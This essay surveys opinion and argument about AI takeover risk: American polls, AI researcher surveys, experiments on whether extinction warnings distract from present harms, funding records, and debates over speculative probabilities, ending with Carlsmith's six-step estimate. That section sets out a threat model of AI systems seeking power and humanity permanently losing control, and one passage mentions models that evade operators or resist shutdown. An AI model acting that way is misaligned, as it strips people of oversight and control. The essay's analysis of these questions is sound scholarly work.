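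Most polling by income covers attitudes to AI in general, not to takeover. In Quinnipiac University Poll (2025), a computer scientist at the university summed up the April 2025 results by saying that people with higher incomes tended to see AI as a benefit, while others saw it as a threat. A year later, Fox News found that 54 per cent of voters in households earning $100,000 or more viewed AI favourably, compared with 43 per cent of all voters. Among women without a college degree, 60 per cent viewed it unfavourably. These polls suggest that more privileged people like AI more. They do not show that poorer people fear takeover, because poorer people may dislike AI for other reasons, such as expecting to lose their jobs.

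Women are warier of AI than men. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults from August 2024. Twenty-two per cent of men and 12 per cent of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. The gap was wider among AI experts, at 63 per cent of men and 36 per cent of women. This fits Whittaker's observation that women raised many of the earliest concerns about AI, though Pew asked about effects of every kind.

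Young people are warier too, at least of AI in general. In the ABC poll, 65 per cent of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of those aged 40 and over.

There is less evidence on race. McClain and colleagues could not report the views of Black or Hispanic experts separately because too few had replied. The Blaze asked Politico for details of the people in Politico's poll but received no answer by The Blaze's deadline.

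Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes psychological research, found that demographic characteristics together explained only 8 per cent of the variation in people's overall concern about AI. Being a woman and being spiritual predicted slightly more concern, and political alignment made no statistically significant difference. The data date from October 2025 and cover 16 separate concerns, according to the longer report by Travis M. An overall score could hide differences on particular concerns, and political differences do appear when pollsters ask about extinction.

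Those differences seem to be recent. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026, 61 per cent of liberals and 44 per cent of conservatives were. Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports that the parties barely differ on AI in daily life. In the table, "left" and "right" mean Democrats and Republicans, liberals and conservatives, or groups that Politico sorted by their vote in 2024.

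| Source | Answer | Left (%) | Right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51 | 50 |
| YouGov, early 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46 | 37 |
| YouGov, 2026 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 61 | 44 |
| The Blaze, on Politico's poll, September 2026 | AI poses a significant risk to humanity or will almost certainly destroy it | 43 | 34 |
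| The Pulse of NH, on the ABC poll, October 2026 | High risk of human extinction | 40 | 24 |

People on the left are more worried on all four questions about extinction, but the fear is found in too many groups to belong to one subculture. Even in the ABC poll, about a quarter of Republicans see a high risk.

But these figures are all American. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025, and that the share was lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed. A worry can be common in one rich country and less common elsewhere, so a critic can still object to Americans setting the world's priorities.

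### The public and AI researchers

Experts are much more optimistic about AI than the public is. McClain and colleagues also surveyed 1,013 US-based experts, drawn from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. Only 15 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 51 per cent of the public. Three-quarters of the experts, but only a quarter of the public, expected AI to benefit them personally.

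Many researchers nevertheless give extinction a substantial probability. AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, conducted its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About a tenth replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the replies, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports.

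In one question, researchers estimated how probable it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces that wording from the 2023 round. The median answer rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent in the new round, and the mean rose from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. Portfolio combines three versions of the question and reports that 51 per cent of researchers put the probability at 10 per cent or more.

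The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a few researchers moving from 5 to 10 per cent can double the median. Grace (2022) suggested this as one reason for an inconsistency in an earlier round. The median answer was 10 per cent for catastrophe caused by humans failing to control AI but only 5 per cent for extinction from AI in general, although a particular cause cannot be more probable than all causes together. Different people answered the two questions, which may also explain the inconsistency.

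Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, refused to take part in the 2023 round. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), an unsigned blog post, reports that about 3 per cent of researchers raised existential risk when a University College London (UCL) survey let them name their own concerns. The two surveys' results are compatible, because a researcher who never brings up extinction unprompted may still put its probability at 10 per cent when asked for a number.

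A low response rate is a further problem, because people who reply may differ from those who don't. In an extreme case, the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median answer of about 50 per cent to a similar question. AI Impacts surveyed a much broader group, and the bias could be in either direction. Worried researchers may be keener to reply, but AI Impacts thinks its survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues it draws on.

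Not all experts share the critics' assumption that one must choose between present and future dangers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over several rounds. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continued as usual. "Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. Five risks, including inequality and unemployment as well as weapons and cyberattacks, stayed above 10 per cent even with practical safeguards in place.

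In a newer survey, more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Some may have been worried about job losses or cyberattacks, so the figure does not measure how many fear takeover.

### Whether people are repeating what they hear

A majority can be wrong about the future, and its opinion can come from the few people whose influence the critics resent. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with humanity's future. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Politico began polling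 on 13 September and CBS on 16 September, so some respondents were probably repeating what they had just seen in the news.

The news cannot explain all of it, since more than half of Americans had already called the destruction of humanity likely in October 2025. Longer trends are also hard to interpret. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in summer 2023, and was 52 per cent again in June 2026. The jump followed the release of ChatGPT, the open letter and Hinton's departure from Google, so people may have been reacting to the product, the warnings or both.

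*AI message testing August 2026* (2026), by the consultancy Engagious, offers a more direct clue. It told people that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of catastrophic risks. Liberals found that a fairly convincing reason to worry, but conservatives did not. This matches YouGov's trend, in which only liberals became more concerned. However, party loyalty could produce the same pattern now that a Republican president dismisses the danger. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 per cent of people had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, though they could still believe the warnings.

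### Politicians and movements outside technology

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, from townships, towns and counties across the country. Majorities expected AI to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation. Most favoured regulating AI, and by 2023 so did most of the Republicans. But support for regulation is poor evidence of a fear of takeover. Engagious found that people backed its six proposed policies, including a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

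By September 2026 the fear of extinction had entered national politics. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, proposed a bill to ban developing artificial superintelligence. Two days after Coxon resigned, the progressive outlet Zeteo published *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), which collected warnings from nine AI experts and presented them as warnings that critics of AI had been giving for years. In 2023, left-wing critics such as Gebru had treated such warnings as a diversion.

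The conservative outlet The Blaze wrote that both sides of politics had "the same fear". President Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and rejected a ban, saying America should lead the AI race. But in Politico's poll, 44 per cent of people on the right wanted to pause AI development and 40 per cent wanted it to continue unabated. On the left, 58 per cent wanted a pause.

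## Experiments and records on whether takeover talk distracts from present harms

According to the distraction argument, talk of takeover draws attention and resources away from present harms. Researchers can test this more easily than most of the sceptics' case because, if it is right, attention to present harms or resources for them should fall measurably as warnings increase. In experiments, public concern about present harms has not consistently fallen. The evidence on officials' time and research money is much more limited.

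### The four alleged effects

Most critics have stated the argument in a sentence or two. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it from two premises. One premise is that talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate discussions of AI policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
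- It leads politicians to write laws about AI that does not exist yet.

The other premise is that talk with these effects distracts from the harm AI does today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence for the 2023 *Nature* editorial's suggestion that fear of extinction caused the rise. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted investors and the resulting rush alarmed people. More investment could also pay for work on present problems.

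AI executives are prominent in policy discussions, but many other people also signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Swoboda and colleagues attribute the executives' prominence to the power and money they already had. Tobacco and energy companies also dominated debates about their products, usually by playing down the risks. Swoboda and colleagues concede that lobbying for self-regulation could well distract from present harms, but say companies in most industries do it.

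They find little evidence that companies consistently steer discussion towards the future. For example, when Google's Gemini produced biased and historically inaccurate images, its chief executive called them "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline. They also cite a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers that the company used restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators to safety risks, and infer that it wanted less discussion of every kind of harm. That inference is weak, because a company can stop employees from discussing present harms and still talk freely about distant dangers.

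Their main legislative example is California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. A critic could answer that the legislators had already spent their time on the vetoed bill.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, although they accept that some distraction is possible. For example, cleaning bias out of training data may do nothing to prevent a takeover, so a laboratory with few engineers might have to choose between the two. Their standard is demanding, because critics need only one of the four effects to be real and harmful, and a lack of evidence that takeover talk causes an effect does not rule that effect out.

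One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on this risk, so independent evidence is especially useful.

### Three experiments with headlines

The best evidence of that kind comes from Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They preregistered the experiments, meaning they filed their predictions in advance. Study 1 recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, Study 2 recruited 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and Study 3 recruited 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part in more than one study.

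Some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential risk. Others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In Study 1, they rated how capable AI was of causing each. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this question mixed up likelihood with impact, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Study 3 used all three questions.

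The table shows the effect of reading the existential headlines, in points on the rating scale. A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. The p-values are adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and a few of those would probably seem to succeed by luck.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
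|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of causing existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| Capability of causing existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability of causing existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability of causing present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability of causing present harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability of causing present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
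| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential risks. They did not make people rate it as less capable of causing present harms, and in Study 1 that rating also rose.

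The one result that favours the critics is a fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, where people who had read about existential risk thought present harms would matter less. Its p-value of 0.051 is so close to the usual cut-off of 0.05 that this alone is a poor reason to dismiss it. Study 3 gives a better reason for doubt, because it had more participants and found a small rise that could easily be chance. However, Study 3 had no British participants, so it could not check whether the fall in Study 2 had come from them. In Study 2 the same headlines also seemed to make present harms look more likely, though that result is weaker. People who come to see a harm as less serious but more likely are not obviously distracted from it.

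In Study 3, participants rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, but rated the two about equally on impact. Hoes and Gilardi write that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which is a more careful claim than their title. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) reports that participants in Friedrich's earlier experiment, from 2023, were more supportive of tackling present harms after encountering concerns about AI safety.

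These experiments measure how a message changes people's opinions soon after they read it, so they can't show the effect of months of coverage. They also don't make people choose between risks. Participants can rate two risks nine out of ten, but newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. If an editor drops a story about faulty welfare software to make room for one about extinction, readers never see the first story. Hoes and Gilardi chose the headlines themselves, so their experiment can't detect that kind of distraction. It also doesn't measure changes to budgets or laws. A minister could move money from one problem to the other after meeting a chief executive, even if voters' opinions hadn't changed.

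The experiments fit the ABC poll of October 2026, in which extinction still came last after weeks of prominent warnings.

### Laws, searches, grants and news

Grunewald's 2023 study looks for distraction in public records by tracking attention to present harms after the open letters of that spring. Häggström cites the study as showing that AI ethics, the field that concentrates on those harms, gained substantially in attention and resources over the rest of the year. Both Grunewald and Häggström say they are closer to the AI safety side. Swoboda and colleagues take much of their evidence on attention from Grunewald, so their agreement with him is not independent confirmation.

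The policy record is mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight biased software, had complained that month that putting hypothetical dangers first shifted resources and "legislative attention" away from existing ones, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". Britain's AI Safety Summit in November is better evidence for the critics. Of its four roundtables on risk, three covered subjects related to existential risk and one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international and national processes were the best place to deal with present harms.

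Groups working on present harms also kept raising money. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with a 2021 grant of $0.57 million over five years. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, but didn't say when they would spend it.

But growth in both fields does not show what would have happened without the warnings. Häggström describes two possibilities. If the fields share a fixed amount of attention, any gain for AI safety is a loss for AI ethics. If the warnings increase the total, some of the new attention may go to AI ethics, which benefits whenever the total grows by more than AI safety gains.

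Suppose the pool grows from 100 units to 160 and the part going to AI safety grows from 30 units to 70, so AI ethics rises from 70 to 90. That rise doesn't show whether the warnings helped or hurt AI ethics, because we don't know what would have happened without them. The warnings reduced the amount going to AI ethics by 20 units if ChatGPT alone would have raised it to 110, but added 10 if ChatGPT alone would have raised it only to 80.

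Grunewald's search data may show such a hidden loss. After the warnings, Google searches about copyright rose by 1.3 standard deviations (a measure of how much a series normally varies). But in Grunewald's statistical model, which allows for growing interest in AI generally, each rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches about copyright. If the model is right, copyright searches would have risen even more without the warnings.

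The corresponding estimate was −0.1 for "AI ethics" and +0.3 for the Algorithmic Justice League. For ten of the 14 topics, it was indistinguishable from zero. The model assumes that no hidden cause apart from general interest in AI affects searches on both subjects, which Grunewald admits is unrealistic. Copyright is also a much wider subject than AI.

News coverage gives little support to the complaint that talk of extinction crowds out other concerns about AI. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 42,853 news articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. It used a language model to extract the negative effects of AI that the articles described, and grouped them into six categories. Societal risks were the most common, followed by legal and rights-related risks, unsafe content and cognitive risks. Existential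 risks came fifth, ahead only of environmental risks.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) studied six countries over the same period in a companion paper, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*. They sorted the risks differently and found that socioeconomic and environmental risks got the most coverage. Right-leaning American outlets wrote most about malicious use of AI, and left-leaning ones about socioeconomic and environmental risks.

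Both studies cover only articles in English that the researchers could read without paying. A ranking over nearly three years does not show whether stories about present harms became less common in the weeks when the warnings were loudest. The data also end well before the warnings of 2026.

### Officials' time and research money

Critics can accept all of this about public concern and still keep their main point. In PopSci's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, says that talk of hypothetical dangers distracts regulators as well as the public. Regulators' time and research budgets are limited in a way that public concern is not.

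*AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) argues that people give existential risk too much weight because it makes good headlines, and that technology leaders with a financial interest in AI have too large a part in debates on its ethics. It cites an admission by William MacAskill, a leading longtermist philosopher, that longtermism favours moving resources from present needs, such as those of the global poor, towards preventing existential catastrophes. It also quotes the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, who asks why anyone would pay for malaria nets "when there's a robot apocalypse to halt". *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, a shorter piece by Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, adds that bias and misinformation seem trivial compared with annihilation, and that talk of catastrophe steers investors towards philosophers who study future threats.

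MacAskill's admission matters, but the people who lose out in his example are those who need malaria nets. An effective altruist who starts giving to AI safety might otherwise have given to global health, and perhaps would never have funded research on biased hiring software. The switch could therefore reduce aid to the poor without reducing funding for AI ethics. Jecker and colleagues argue from principle and do not measure how much money or attention has moved. They also want people to take existential risk seriously alongside other dangers, so they object to its dominance, not to work on it.

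AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates how AI and automated decisions affect people, makes more concrete claims about money and access. In its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. They also cite the Alignment Project, a research fund that Britain's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with money from governments, companies and philanthropists. When they read OpenAI's and Anthropic's job advertisements that August, they saw fewer research posts on AI's effects on society than on more speculative dangers, though they give no count.

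These sums are much larger than the Ford Foundation's grants to the Algorithmic Justice League, but a large budget for one field does not show that the money came from the other. It is more reasonable to suspect this of public money, because a government that funds alignment research could have spent the same money on checking the software that decides welfare claims, but showing that it would have done so requires evidence about the budget. Silva and Oduro's count of conference papers has the same problem, since safety research can overtake ethics research while both grow.

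Loi and colleagues give one detailed case about officials' time. In 2022 a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed Max Katz in the office of US senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that a donor worried about existential risk had access to an important office, but not that Heinrich neglected anything as a result. During 2023 members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections, though introducing a bill is easy. Records showing whether officials moved hearings or staff time from present harms to future ones would be much stronger evidence either way.

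Loi and colleagues also explain why some funders would neglect present harms on purpose. Longtermists often compare causes by multiplying the probability of an outcome by the number of people it would affect. By this method, a one per cent chance of affecting a trillion future people counts as ten billion people, more than are alive today. A funder who reasons this way will nearly always put slightly reducing the risk of extinction ahead of making welfare software fairer. Loi and colleagues conclude that longtermist methods leave the two outlooks "structurally at odds", because one framework overrides the other by design.

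This is a strong objection to that method of setting priorities, but it applies only to people who use it. Someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in her lifetime has enough reason to act without considering people not yet born. She can also believe that people wrongly refused benefits have rights that no calculation can override.

### Rules for both kinds of risk

Competition for time and money would matter less if the same rules dealt with both kinds of risk. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) come close to saying this is possible. They want institutions that reduce existing risks and leave society well placed to handle new ones as it learns about them. They think present harms should come first, partly because they have little confidence that a society that has not done the hard work on today's risks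 will manage future ones. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues similarly that researchers can reduce existential risk by working on tangible problems, without making extinction a global priority.

AlgorithmWatch's proposal is narrower than a single set of rules for everything. Loi and colleagues want to start from people's rights and address concrete harms, while setting up "robust guardrails" for an uncertain future. They hope today's decisions will create institutions that can handle whatever comes. Their proposals include assessments of how a system affects fundamental rights, which would focus much more on present uses than on the chance of a takeover.

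The measures needed against present harms and against takeover partly overlap. An inspectorate that could demand a company's records and block a release would be useful against both a biased system and one that evades its operators. It would need different tests for each, because checking how a model treats applicants of different races doesn't show whether the model resists shutdown. If the inspectorate had staff for only one of those tests, someone would still have to choose between them.

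## The charge of speculation, tests of AI systems and the incidents of 2026

Critics who want more attention for present harms often say that those harms are real, while AI takeover is speculative. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) defines speculation as "conceptualizing beyond the factual", which is broad enough to include weather forecasts. People who use the word as a criticism usually mean one of four narrower complaints.

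### Four meanings of "speculative"

One complaint is that nobody has ever observed an AI takeover, a fact everyone in the debate accepts. Nobody has observed a war in which two nuclear powers destroy each other either, and few people call that fear idle. The complaint is stronger if smaller events of the same kind ought to come first, because their absence would then be reassuring, but it weakens if such events begin to occur.

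Another complaint is that no base rate supports a probability of AI takeover. A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable cases, and forecasters usually start from one. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the base rate for human extinction is zero, so any estimate of the threat from technology ought to start from zero. The post concedes that this is only mild comfort, since humans could not observe a record that included their own extinction.

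Sceptics also complain that the argument chains together many uncertain steps. A story can be improbable as a whole even when each part sounds likely. If it needs six things to be true, and each has a 70 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all six is about 12 per cent.

The most damaging complaint, if it is right, is that no evidence could refute the worry, because people who hold it can respond to every uneventful year by saying that AI is not yet capable enough.

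These complaints need different answers. If researchers caught AI systems acting against their operators, that would answer the complaint that nobody has seen this happen. But it would not supply a base rate, and most steps in the chain would remain as uncertain as before.

### The *Nature* editorial and Price's reply

The charge of speculation appeared most prominently in a June 2023 *Nature* editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Most of the editorial is about how doomsday talk affects competition between nations and who gets heard. The editors quoted Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, who said that letters from industry leaders were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". They also pointed out that a race to build AI weapons was already under way and could itself end in catastrophe.

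None of this bears on whether AI could take over. The editors gave their view on that question in their closing lines, where they contrasted "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" with "serious discussion about actual risks". By writing "actual", they assumed that takeover is not a real risk, which is the point in dispute. Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) complained that the editors had dismissed the concern "pretty summarily, without engagement". The post also mocked "AGI Doomster Twitter", so the complaint did not come only from people who already feared AI.

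In a fuller reply, *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the editors overlooked a basic rule of risk management: the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He borrows an illustration from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many people for heart attacks they are not having, because sending one real patient home could be fatal. A criminal court does the reverse and lets some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is such a grave mistake. In both places, how much evidence is enough depends on how bad each kind of error would be.

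His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets' seals had warned six months earlier that the seals could fail disastrously. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, they argued for hours that launching was too dangerous, but their managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The NASA engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed afterwards put the risk at about 1 in 100.

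Price suggests a stricter standard for AI, taken from commercial aviation. Airlines have about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per ten million flights. He calls this a very crude upper limit on the risk that people should accept from a technology that threatens the species. The comparison is crude because people take the risk of flying repeatedly and would take the risk of takeover once, but no reasonable adjustment would make a 1 per cent chance of extinction acceptable.

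Price admits that the cases differ in ways that favour the sceptics. The shuttle engineers had worked on the part whose failure they predicted, while nobody has yet designed the AI systems that people fear. He also answers two objections. The first is that AI offers no objective probabilities. Price replies that the shuttle engineers had no large trials to draw on either, and that risk managers often have to work with rough expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. The second is "Pascal's mugging", in which a minute chance of an enormous harm seems to justify any demand. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from minute.

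That last reply is only as reliable as the probabilities it uses. If they are guesses, a mugger could avoid the objection by claiming a higher probability.

### Whether the probabilities can guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two Princeton computer scientists who later wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, think that probabilities of AI existential risk are only guesses. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they identify three ways a forecaster could convince a sceptic that a probability is sound.

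A forecaster can estimate a risk by counting past cases, as an insurer does with car accidents. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as the past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

A forecaster can also reason from a reliable model, as astronomers do with asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to work out how often large ones occur and how much energy an impact would need to throw up enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable model of how technology and government will develop.

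That leaves personal judgement, which a forecaster could defend by pointing to a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records are useless for very rare events. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always knows the true probability of an event. A second knows it too but never gives a figure below 1 per cent, and so overstates a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of ten thousand. The two would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for the logarithmic score, a standard scoring rule, to have a 95 per cent chance of ranking the first higher. With the Brier score, another common rule, they would need about a trillion.

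The estimates also vary widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament on the risk of human extinction. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The median among "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting events such as elections and wars, was 0.38 per cent. The tournament paid people to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

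Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most of the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI can transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers and because the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism. They acknowledge that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but they leave those aside because they think whoever wants to restrict people's freedom has to justify the numbers. They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

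Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case against numerical estimates of the risk, but their advice goes further than that case supports. One reader commented beneath the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, let alone that they would make things worse, as Narayanan and Kapoor claim. The same reader asked why governments shouldn't also want policies that help if the risk is high. Another commenter pointed out that the asteroid comparison hides how unclear it is what "doing nothing" about AI would mean. Astronomers can say how great the danger from an asteroid would be if everyone did nothing, because its path doesn't depend on what people do. The danger from AI comes entirely from what people do, and companies already try to make their products controllable because customers want that.

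Price and the two Princeton critics, Narayanan and Kapoor, agree that the harm a mistake would do determines who has to prove what. They disagree less than they seem to, because they are discussing different decisions. Price is asking whether to take a danger seriously, which does little harm, while Narayanan and Kapoor are asking whether the state may stop people from building something, which can do a great deal. Price's own example of the criminal court suggests that stopping people should require better evidence. A government could, without contradicting itself, pay for research on takeover and refuse to ban a class of models on the same thin evidence. Requiring companies to test models before release is a harder case because it restricts people, though much less than a ban does.

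### Carlsmith's six steps

The complaint about chained steps is easiest to assess with a worked estimate. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) divided the case for worry into six claims about the period up to 2070. He gave each claim a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters for their own probabilities, which Carlsmith published in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* The table gives both sets in per cent.

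| Claim about the period up to 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that make plans, understand what power would bring them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power | 65 | 80 |
| There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80 | 90 |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40 | 58 |
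| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65 | 25 |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40 | 5 |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95 | 40 |
| All six claims are true | 5 | 1 |

Carlsmith's total comes from multiplication: 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 is about 0.051, or 5 per cent.

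Carlsmith's total changes greatly if only two of his six figures change, the one for a trillion dollars of damage and the one for permanent loss of power. With the superforecasters' 25 and 5 per cent, the total falls to about 0.25 per cent, or one in 400. With 90 and 80 per cent, which a pessimist could defend, it rises to 14 per cent, nearly 60 times as high. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the steps, his total ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. He called the estimate unstable and said it moved between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood and whatever he was considering. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 per cent.

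A sceptic concludes that the total contains no information beyond the opinions that went into it. The largest disagreements are also about the later steps, for which nobody has data. The last step isn't a forecast, because whether an AI takeover would be a catastrophe is partly a moral question, as Carlsmith points out.

People who worry about AI takeover say that the dispute over the exact figure hardly matters, because even one in 400 is about 25,000 times the accident rate that Price takes from airlines. That would follow if one in 400 were a well-founded lower limit, but it is only the product of a different set of opinions. A sceptic who puts two of the steps at 1 per cent will get a much smaller number.

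Chained estimates can also be too low. Carlsmith warns that people struggle to fully imagine that the earlier steps have come true, so they rate the later ones as less likely than they should. People are also reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so the more steps an argument has, the lower its total tends to be. And a takeover could happen without all six claims being true, for example if someone deployed a dangerous system that did not look attractive. The superforecasters' answers fit this warning, since their figures for the six steps multiply to about 0.2 per cent, but they gave 1 per cent when they estimated the overall probability. Part of the gap may be a statistical artefact, because the product of a group's medians doesn't generally equal the group's median for the product.

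Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, argues that the usual totals mislead in the other direction. Suppose ten models of the future seem equally plausible, and nine put the risk at 0.1 per cent and the tenth at 50 per cent. The average is about 5 per cent, although the risk is slight in nine cases out of ten. Bates treats the uncertainty in each step as a range and gets a best estimate of 1.6 per cent, with a better than even chance that the true risk is below 3 per cent. This usefully corrects the impression given by a single number, but it is less useful for deciding what to do, because someone who does not know which of the ten models is right still faces a risk of about 5 per cent.

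When Carlsmith posted *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one commenter thought its 5 per cent estimate of the chance of catastrophe was much too low. The estimate implies 95 per cent confidence that there will be no catastrophe, and the commenter saw no grounds for such confidence. Readers may find the same figure alarmist or complacent, depending on which side they think has to prove its case.

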